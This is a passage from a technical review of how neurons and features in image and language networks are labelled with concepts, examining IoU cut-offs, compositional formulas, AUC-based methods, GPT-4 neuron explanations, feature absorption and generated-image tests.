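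There are about 12 billion ways to build a formula of length three by adding one concept at a time, too many to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. They took the ten best single concepts, combined each with every concept in the vocabulary, kept the ten best results and repeated the step, up to a length of ten concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of length ten.

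The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten, which adds pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields, reaches 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general rather than to bullrings in particular.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that IoU favours longer formulas by design. The search selects formulas for their high IoU, which then serves as the evidence that they are good. On ResNet-18, a formula of length three had a higher IoU than the single concept for 99.8 per cent of units.

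A formula could pick up noise by adding concepts that overlap with the unit's activity by chance. Suppose a label has an IoU of I/U, and "OR" adds a concept covering a further a pixels where the unit is active and b pixels where it isn't. The new IoU is (I + a)/(U + b), which is higher than before whenever a/b exceeds I/U. If the old IoU was 0.05, the unit needs to be active on only about one in 21 of the added pixels. That is about ten times its average rate of one in 200, so an unrelated concept with thousands of images will rarely raise the IoU. But a scene with ten photographs can raise it if the unit happens to be active over half of one photograph. With more than a thousand concepts to try at every step, some such accidents are likely. One could measure their effect by choosing formulas on half of the images and scoring them on the other half.

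However, noise alone would not produce a list of nine sports grounds. Mu and Andreas inspected the length-ten formulas of 128 random units and judged that 69 per cent described a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent of the units were polysemantic. This count depends partly on the reader's judgement. In 28 of the 88 meaningful formulas, the words were not obviously related, and if those 28 are not counted as meaningful, the share falls to 47 per cent. For example, Mu and Andreas read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. People infer a theme from examples in the same way when they look at top-activating images.

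Mu and Andreas's better evidence comes from altered images. The unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks. A formula that had only fitted noise would be unlikely to predict this. But they chose the examples to illustrate the point, so the examples show that some formulas are right, but not how many.

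Makinwa and colleagues proposed another measure, Detection Accuracy, which is the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the unit's active region overlaps that concept. By this measure, the single-concept label scored higher than the length-three formula for 56 per cent of ResNet-18's units and lower for 43 per cent. On AlexNet, it scored higher for only 38 per cent. About half of the units therefore seem to gain nothing from a longer label.

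Detection Accuracy is biased towards concepts that fill the whole picture, because any active region will overlap them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports that most of Network Dissection's labels on ResNet-18 are scenes, which fill the whole picture. The paper also compares single-concept labels with formulas of length three on several measures and finds little difference. The average IoU was 0.05 for single concepts and 0.08 for formulas, but the average share of a unit's most active area that lay on the labelled concept was 14 and 15 per cent respectively.

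The published formula for a unit may depend on the search method as well as on the unit, because beam search can discard a short formula with a low IoU that would have led to the best long one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones.

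### Ranking images without a cut-off

Overlap methods need an activation cut-off and pixel-level annotations. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that needs neither and uses only a list of the concepts in each image. INVERT reduces a unit's activation map to one number, usually the average, and measures how well this number separates images that contain a concept from images that don't, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If every image with the concept is paired with every image without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

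In the first example, three of the six photographs contain dogs, with activations of 9.0, 8.2 and 0.2, and three don't, with activations of 5.1, 4.6 and 0.0. The spaniel and the terrier each outrank all three photographs without dogs, but the greyhound outranks only the kitchen. The dog photograph therefore ranks higher in 7 of 9 pairs, which gives "dog" an AUC of 0.78. All four photographs with grass outrank the two without it, so "grass" has an AUC of 1. The two strongest photographs contain both a dog and grass, so the choice between the labels depends on the weaker activations.

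Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, where the right label is known. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the units, and Network Dissection found it for about 19 per cent. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage here because each classifier output is a single number, with no map to overlay on the picture, and the pixel masks came from rectangular boxes drawn around objects. On two networks that label every pixel, and so gave Network Dissection proper maps, it scored 95 per cent on both, while INVERT scored 99 and 95 per cent.

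INVERT can also produce formulas, and it tends to choose narrow ones unless a label has to cover a minimum share of the images. For one unit of ResNet-18, it chose "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which has an AUC of 0.96 but fits only 0.3 per cent of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 1 per cent, INVERT chose a formula about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. They call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. The activations don't determine the right balance, so a researcher using INVERT has to choose it, instead of choosing an activation cut-off.

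Another advantage of the AUC is its standard significance test, which gives the probability that a unit unrelated to the concept would separate the images this well. The test assumes that the researcher chose the concept in advance, but INVERT picks the best of 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 74 of these would pass by chance for a unit unrelated to all of them. A significant result for the best label is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher corrects for the number of labels tried.

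A high AUC can also be misleading if the concept is rare. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 in each class. If a unit has an AUC of 0.99 for one class, an average image of that class outranks 99 per cent of the images from other classes, but about 500 of them outrank it. The unit's 50 strongest images might include none from the class. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each of 18 measures dropped when they removed correct concept annotations or added wrong ones. IoU passed both tests, but AUC did not, and they advise against relying on AUC alone.

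IoU and AUC often lead to different labels for the same unit. Bykov and colleagues applied both methods to a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In its last block of layers, INVERT's single-concept labels had an average AUC of 0.90 but an average IoU of only 0.006, below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Network Dissection's own labels had an average IoU of 0.058 and an AUC of 0.84. One block earlier, the concepts with the best overlap had an average AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. Their average IoU was 0.012, so nearly all of those units would have had no label under the 0.04 threshold.

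## The two cut-offs behind an overlap label

Network Dissection uses two cut-offs to turn continuous quantities into yes-or-no decisions. The activation cut-off determines where a unit counts as active, and the score cut-off determines how much the unit must overlap with a concept to be given that label. Bau and colleagues set the first at the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations and the second at an IoU of 0.04.

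Moving the activation cut-off changes the set of active positions and therefore the IoU of every concept, so a different concept may have the highest IoU. Moving the score cut-off doesn't change any IoU. It only affects whether the unit is labelled with its highest-scoring concept or left unlabelled.

The six photographs from the first example show this on a small scale, with each photograph counted as a single position:

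| Activation cut-off | Active photographs | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "grass" | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Spaniel, terrier | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | dog |
| 5 | Spaniel, terrier, football pitch | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | grass |
| 4 | Spaniel, terrier, football pitch, golf course | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.00 | grass |

With an activation cut-off of 8, no score cut-off could give the unit the label "grass". A score cut-off of 0.7 would leave it unlabelled.

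### What an IoU of 0.04 demands

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is stricter for some concepts than for others, depending on their size. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the value surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues give no reason for it.

Let q be the share of all pixels on which the unit is active, p the share that the concept covers, and I the share that belongs to both. The union is q + p − I, so an IoU of at least 0.04 requires

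I ≥ 0.04(q + p)/1.04

The activation cut-off fixes q at about 0.005. Dividing I by q gives the share of the unit's active pixels that must lie on the concept, and dividing I by p gives the share of the concept's pixels that must be active. If the unit's activity were unrelated to the concept, we would expect a share p of its active pixels to lie on the concept.

| Concept's share of all pixels | Active pixels that must lie on the concept | Expected by chance | Concept pixels that must be active |
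|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 0.02% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 5% | 42% | 5% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% | 4% |

For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a unit can earn the label with only 8 per cent precision (the share of its active pixels that lie on the concept) and 8 per cent recall (the share of the concept's pixels that it covers). This overlap is low in absolute terms, but it is about 15 times what would be expected by chance. For the larger concepts in the table, the required overlap is still about eight times chance. The best detectors easily exceed the requirement. Zhou and colleagues report units for buses and airplanes with IoUs above 0.25. For a concept of this size, an IoU of 0.25 would require 40 per cent of the active pixels to lie on it.

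An overlap of eight times chance is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the algorithm picks the best match from 1,197 concepts. A few images can also produce a large overlap with a rare concept by luck, as they can with a logical formula.

The bar also excludes some concepts because of their size alone. An IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so with q at 0.005 no unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02 per cent or more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, even if it detects the concept perfectly. Suppose that sky covers 20 per cent of the pixels and a unit is more active on every sky pixel than on any other pixel. Network Dissection counts the unit as active on only the top 0.5 per cent of pixels. These are all sky, but the IoU is 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, so the unit doesn't get the label.

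These figures are simplified because the method computes its sums only on images annotated for the concept's category. On those images, the unit may be active on more or less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels, and the concept usually covers a larger share of the pixels than it does in the whole dataset. For example, if the 47 whole-image texture labels shared their images equally, each would cover about 2.1 per cent of the pixels in the sum. To reach the 0.04 cut-off, a unit active on 0.5 per cent of those pixels would need 20 per cent of its active pixels to fall on the texture, while a unit active on 1 per cent would need only 12 per cent. The share needed therefore varies between units and between categories, even though the cut-off is the same for all of them.

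### Counting interpretable units

Bau and colleagues state that their qualitative results are insensitive to the IoU cut-off. They write that other values change how many units count as detectors in each network, but that the relative order of the networks remains stable. Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim. Neither paper supports it with counts at other cut-offs, but it is plausible if scores are distributed similarly across networks.

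The method doesn't guarantee that networks will rank the same way if the IoU cut-off changes. Suppose network A has 100 detectors of different concepts with IoUs between 0.04 and 0.06, and network B has 60 with IoUs above 0.10. A leads if the cut-off is 0.04, and B leads if it is 0.08. Researchers have to check each comparison to see whether real networks behave like this. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) keeps both original cut-offs when it compares a ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt, a newer design that Bau and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

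Stable rankings would not make the counts themselves stable, because many units have scores close to the bar. For single-concept labels, La Rosa and colleagues report these average scores:

| Network | Trained on | Average IoU of the best label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Scenes | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DenseNet-161 | Scenes | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet | Scenes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.02 |
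| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The 0.04 cut-off is near the middle of these scores. If the scores of the scene-trained ResNet-18's units were normally distributed, about 75 per cent of the units would pass a cut-off of 0.03, 63 per cent would pass 0.04 and 50 per cent would pass 0.05. These percentages are rough because the true distribution is probably skewed. Still, a claim that "most units in this layer are interpretable" could be true at one of these cut-offs and false at the next.

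*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also claims that only a small fraction of units pass even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors. The same averages cast some doubt on this, though Bau and colleagues used a much deeper ResNet, so the two networks may not be comparable. Their headline figure, the number of unique detectors, doesn't show what fraction of units pass either, because several passing units can share a concept.

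The statement about stable rankings also says nothing about the activation cut-off, which is the one that can change a unit's label.

### Moving the activation cut-off

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the activation cut-off by varying the share of activations that count as active from 0.25 to 4 per cent in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Below 0.5 per cent, they found fewer object labels because the active regions missed some objects. Above 0.5 per cent, more units got labels for colours, textures and other general concepts. With a loose cut-off, the colour brown was the best label for two units they examined, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses.

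They chose 0.5 per cent because a tight cut-off reveals which specific concepts a unit is selective for. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what activates the unit most. But it also means the number of object detectors in a network depends partly on a setting chosen to bring out such detectors.

La Rosa and colleagues covered a wider range, from the top 0.5 per cent to the top 50 per cent. They used logical formulas to label 100 random units of a ResNet-18. As the range widened, colours became more common in the labels and objects became less common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis with a similar experiment, also reports an increase in colours, but reports a decrease in scenes rather than objects.

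All three works report how common each category of label is, but not how many units changed their label. The category figures give only a minimum for that number. If one unit switched from "horse" to "painting" and another from "painting" to "horse", the share of object labels would stay the same. The works therefore show that labels depend on the activation cut-off, but not what proportion of units would keep their labels after a modest change.

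Part of the shift towards colours is arithmetic. With eleven colours in Broden, an average colour covers about 9 per cent of the pixels. Compare it with an object that covers 0.5 per cent:

| Share of pixels on which the unit is active | Highest possible IoU for the colour | Highest possible IoU for the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 0.44 | 0.13 |

A looser cut-off therefore favours large concepts even if the unit's response means the same thing at lower activations. La Rosa and colleagues consider and reject this explanation, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. That argument is weak if the average area is an area per image, because the IoU adds up pixels over all images, and in Broden the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object. Their better argument is that applying ranges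 of the same size to the lowest activations gave a different mix of labels, which the size of the active area can't explain on its own.

Later users of Network Dissection have not always kept the original setting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, used it to study images with small alterations that fool a classifier, and counted the top 5 per cent of activations as active. That is ten times the original share, and it changes what a given IoU means. With q at 0.05, no concept is too large to reach an IoU of 0.04. A concept that covers more than a sixth of the pixels would be expected to reach it by chance:

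(0.05 × 1/6) / (0.05 + 1/6 − 0.05 × 1/6) = 0.04

Anyone who loosens the activation cut-off therefore has to reconsider the score cut-off too, and scores obtained with the top 5 per cent are not comparable with those obtained with the top 0.5 per cent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect when the IoU is used to compare the sets of neurons that matter most for different tasks, because two large sets drawn from the same limited pool must overlap more as they grow.

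### Cut-offs fitted to each unit

In their comparison of measures, Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one activation cut-off that works well for all neurons. They took units whose correct label is known, scored every unit against every label, and checked whether the correct pairings scored higher than the wrong ones. IoU averaged 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though they had tuned its cut-off on 5 per cent of the units in each setting.

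One response is to give each unit its own cut-off. Network Dissection already does this in a limited sense. Its activation cut-off differs from unit to unit, but the share of positions above the cut-off is fixed at 0.5 per cent. A unit for a rare object and a unit for sky therefore count as active on the same share of positions, even if sky covers a hundred times as many positions as the object.

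Setting the cut-off at a percentage of the unit's maximum activation removes this constraint. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tries several cut-offs, counting an image as activating the neuron if its activation is above zero, at least 50 per cent of the maximum, or at least 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, the labels of 19 neurons would count as confirmed. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses 80 per cent to compare labelling methods, and confirms 8 labels from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4. But because the maximum comes from a single image, one unusual photograph can raise the cut-off for the whole dataset, and researchers still have to choose the percentage.

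*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead keeps a top-activating image only if the neuron's activation on it is high enough relative to the neuron's median activation. On a ResNet-50, changing the required ratio from 4 to 12 hardly affected the results, and one measure of label quality in the final layer stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. But the images already had to be among the neuron's strongest, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of including weaker activations. Individual neurons could also have received different labels even though the average scores were similar.

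La Rosa and colleagues let an algorithm divide each unit's non-zero activations into five clusters, and use the cluster boundaries as cut-offs. The top cluster contains the range that Network Dissection uses, but is wider. For formulas of length three, 22 per cent of the active area in this cluster lay on the labelled concept, compared with 15 per cent under the fixed 0.5 per cent cut-off, and the average IoU was 0.09 instead of 0.08. These gains are modest, and a wider range can raise both figures without a better label. They also had to choose the number of clusters, and settled on five because more clusters mostly repeated the same labels, with slightly lower scores.

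### Measures without an activation cut-off

A researcher can avoid the activation cut-off by using the raw activations, which removes the need to decide whether 5.1 counts as active. In the six photographs, the correlation between the activation and the presence of grass is 0.90, compared with 0.37 for dogs. In the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation averaged 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, both somewhat better than the 0.81 for IoU. They think turning activations into yes or no discards useful information.

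Dropping the activation cut-off does not by itself make a measure better. The form of AUC that INVERT uses also works on raw activations, but it averaged 0.76, below IoU. The measures also weight strong and weak activations differently. Correlation gives a great deal of weight to a few very large values, while the AUC uses only the order of the values. This weighting is less arbitrary than a sharp line at 0.5 per cent, but it still affects which label a unit gets. A researcher who wants to count interpretable units needs a score cut-off whichever measure they use.

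Another proposal keeps the activation cut-off but corrects the IoU for chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe a version by Harth that subtracts, for each image, a multiple r of the overlap expected if the active pixels were scattered at random over that image. This reduces the advantage of labels that fill the image, but it can overcorrect. A scene label covers every pixel, so it contains all the active pixels wherever they are. The expected overlap therefore equals the actual overlap, and every scene label scores zero when r is 1. Yet a unit that is active only in photographs of kitchens does carry information about kitchens, because that information comes from which images activate the unit, not from where the active pixels are.

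### Reporting a range of settings

Researchers can also leave the choice open and show what happens at several cut-offs. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) does this for the share of images without a concept that still activate the neurons labelled with it. On images from Google, two of the labels gave these results:

| Activation cut-off | Images without a buffet that activate the "buffet" neurons | Images without a building that activate the "building" neurons |
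|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| Above 20% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Above 40% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Above 60% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The "building" neurons have more false alarms than the "buffet" neurons if any activation counts, but fewer if the cut-off is 40 per cent. So the order of two labels can depend on the cut-off even if the order of whole networks doesn't. On a second set of photographs, from ADE20K, the "buffet" neurons had more false alarms at every cut-off.

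The size of a difference between networks can also depend on the cut-off. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) uses labelled units to compare image generators and reports that a higher activation cut-off lowers its measures and makes the generators easier to tell apart.

Testing several cut-offs is most informative when each result is compared with its own chance level. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* first selects the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons that contribute positively to each task, and finds that these sets overlap more for two tasks from the same domain than for tasks from different domains. It then repeats the analysis with wider selections, each time shuffling the assignment of tasks to domains 10,000 times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance. The difference shrank as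 the selection widened but remained significant throughout (p < 0.0001). That study's cut-off selects neurons, not image positions, but the same procedure would work for concept labels. A researcher would recompute each unit's label at several activation cut-offs, compare its IoU with the chance level for that cut-off, and report how many units kept their label.

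## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Once a researcher has settled on an activation cut-off, a label can still be wrong in two ways. If a unit responds to dogs, the label "animal" is too broad, because it covers many inputs that leave the unit inactive. The label "spaniel" is too narrow, because it leaves out many inputs that activate the unit. Recall and precision measure these errors separately:

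recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

Here A is the set of inputs that strongly activate the unit, C is the set of inputs that contain the labelled concept, and the bars denote the number of inputs in a set. A label that is too narrow has low recall, and a label that is too broad has low precision.

### Which way round the names go

Here the label counts as the prediction and the unit's activity as the truth, so precision and recall are the reverse of what many readers will expect. For example, the share of dogs that a dog detector finds is the precision of the label "dog", not its recall. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that either convention works and that the literature uses both.

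The paper illustrates the two measures with a unit that responds to pets. The probe dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

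When people judge whether a label fits a unit's top-activating examples, they measure only recall, because they see only inputs from A. Of the six photographs in the first example, only the spaniel and the terrier are active at a cut-off of 8. Both show a dog and grass, so "dog" and "grass" each have a recall of 1. A rater might mark down a label as vague as "photograph", but couldn't tell from the top examples that "animal" is worse than "pet".

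Oikarinen and colleagues think measuring recall is perhaps the most common way to evaluate labels, largely because it requires ratings only for the few inputs that activate the unit. Most other measures require knowing which inputs in the whole dataset contain the concept.

### Damaging the concept labels on purpose

A good measure should give a lower score to a label that is too narrow or too broad. To find out which measures do, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known or best-fitting concept and changed the list of inputs that contain the concept. In the missing labels test, they removed each input from the list with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random other inputs until the list was about twice as long, which makes the concept too broad.

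A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of the units in both tests. It had to pass on real units from eight vision and language settings and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real units for 12 of the 18 measures.

| Measure | Score fell when half the labels were missing | Score fell when the labels were doubled | Passed |
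|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC, unit as truth | 95% | 59% | No |
| AUC, concept as truth | 53% | 100% | No |
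| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Of the 18 measures, only F1, AUPRC, IoU, correlation and cosine similarity clearly passed.

Several of these failures affect widely used methods. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations by correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active inputs that the label picks out and the share of inactive inputs that it excludes. The detection score for SAE features is the same average, so it should have the same weakness with broad labels. INVERT uses the AUC with the concept as truth, which often fails to detect missing labels. This is consistent with INVERT's tendency to choose narrow formulas.

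### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, and that a unit is active on exactly those 50. With the correct label, every measure in the next table would be 1. Removing half the concept labels or doubling them gives these scores:

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
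| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

The doubled label is wrong about half of the images it covers, but those 50 errors are only about 0.1% of the 49,950 images on which the unit is inactive. Accuracy and balanced accuracy barely change because they count the 49,900 correct predictions of inactivity as successes, whereas IoU excludes those images.

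Mixing top and random inputs fails for a related reason. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of a unit's activations and 25 at random. In this example, each random image has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrongly labelled, so only about 2.5 per cent of samples would contain any sign that the label is too broad.

For simulated units active on more than 10 per cent of the inputs, every measure except recall detected the doubled labels. Few units that people want to label are active that often, and SAE features rarely are.

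Cosine similarity passes both tests but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so passing doesn't guarantee that a measure is good. The tests also change labels at random, whereas a real label that is too broad covers related things, such as other animals when the unit responds to only one kind. When Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories instead, the results hardly changed. In their separate comparison on units whose correct label is known, recall averaged 0.67 and correlation on top and random inputs averaged 0.66, compared with 0.88 for ordinary correlation.

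### The most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows that explanations with high scores can still have serious flaws. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8.

In one study, researchers tested whether a neuron activates on everything its explanation describes by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. They tested whether the neuron activates on anything else by searching a large corpus for words that activated it and asking GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent of them valid.

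The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. So about a third of the words that fitted an explanation didn't activate its neuron, and half of the words that activated a neuron didn't fit its explanation. The average F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained information. But among these 300, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although all the GPT-4 scores were in a narrow range above 0.8.

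Some explanations were both too broad and too narrow. One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not activate on days without "on" before them. It therefore seems to respond partly to the preposition. Another was explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but words such as "major" and "enormous" activated it about as strongly. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that had missed some of their neuron's activity, and in at least six the missed words included antonyms like these. Most of the missed words were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect of a polysemantic unit.

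They also explain how a poor label can get a high GPT-4 score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, even though its precision is only 0.5.

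In defence of these labels, Bills and colleagues claimed only that such an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. A higher cut-off might have improved the recall, because weak activations on unrelated words would no longer count. But it could only have lowered the precision, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain the precision of 0.64.

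Vague wording also makes it impossible to measure how much too broad a label is until someone decides what it covers. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether pasta counts. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" does not specify whether the neuron should respond to a question mark.

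### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues illustrate their test of a neuron's causal role with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. A researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records a neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the first prompt, but replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001.

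They devised two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. One task was to name a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons with a matching explanation by GPT-4's confidence, swapped the activations of the top 1 per cent, and repeated the test with larger shares, up to all the neurons. The score was the share of 256 prompt pairs for which the output changed as expected.

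On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as the same number of random neurons. The exception was numbers, where the chosen neurons did better than random ones but much worse than the neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words.

That comparison is evidence that the test can be passed. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best matched the words accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. But that 20 per cent is hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as expected. A single neuron might still matter in a task they didn't try. On most of the tasks they tested, choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked as well as using these explanations.

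### Missed objects and skipped words

Units in image networks have similar problems. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any "object detectors" in the hidden layers of CNNs trained to identify objects or scenes?*, examined units from several image classifiers, including some that earlier work had called object detectors. They measured the share of a class's images that activate the unit and the share of other images that activate it. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Measures based on the images that activate a unit most strongly had made the same units look much more selective.

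This is strong evidence against the labels, but weaker evidence that the units detect nothing. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a perfect dog detector would have many false alarms if we treated it as a beagle detector.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce a more systematic kind of gap, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied features that seem to respond to words with a particular first letter. One was active on words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The direction stored for "short" already included the information that the word starts with S, so the SAE could rebuild the model's activations with one active feature instead of two, and training rewards it for using fewer.

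The label "words that start with S" would then have high recall, because the feature is active only on such words, but imperfect precision, because it is inactive on some of them. These exceptions would look arbitrary to anyone who hadn't seen the rest of the dictionary, and none would appear among the top-activating examples. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in many SAEs, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

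### Testing a label on generated images

Researchers can test whether a label is too broad by generating new inputs that fit it. CoSy, a method by Kopf and colleagues, does this for image networks. It uses the label as a prompt for Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text, to produce about 50 pictures. It then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the AUC, computed with the generated pictures instead of photographs that contain the concept.

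The first test of CoSy used 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct labels are known. The correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The output units also responded about as strongly to generated pictures as to real photographs of the same class.

Kopf and colleagues then scored three labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks:

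| Method | Lowest average AUC | Highest average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.73 | 0.96 |

INVERT may have an advantage here because it chooses its labels to maximise AUC. MILAN's labels did little better than chance, but this may be partly because some of them, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard for the image generator to depict. Scores for all methods were lower in early layers, whose units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to name.

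As with INVERT, many other photographs may activate the unit more strongly even when the AUC is high. The generated images of dogs may also contain grass, in which case CoSy would not show that a unit labelled "dog" actually responds to grass.

The method's main limitation is that it can't detect when a label is too narrow. The label "dog" would score as well as "pet" for the unit that responds to pets, since generated dogs activate the unit just as strongly. Real cats in the control set would activate it too, but they are too few to lower the score much. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated inputs alone and suggest using generated images to estimate precision and people's ratings of top examples to estimate recall, then combining the two into an F1 score.

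### Ratings across the whole dataset

A more direct remedy is to ask people which images contain the concept, including images that barely activate the unit. Having raters check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per label. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reduce this cost.

The method more often picks images that are likely to affect the correlation between the unit's activations and the concept. It estimates which images these are using SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, which predicts whether each image contains the concept. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that is ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight. The method then needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

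They also allow for raters' mistakes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowd-work site that they used, raters were wrong about 23 per cent of the time. Suppose that 5 per cent of images contain a concept, and that two out of three raters say an image does. A majority vote would accept this. But if the raters' errors are independent, the probability that the concept is present is

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) = 0.15

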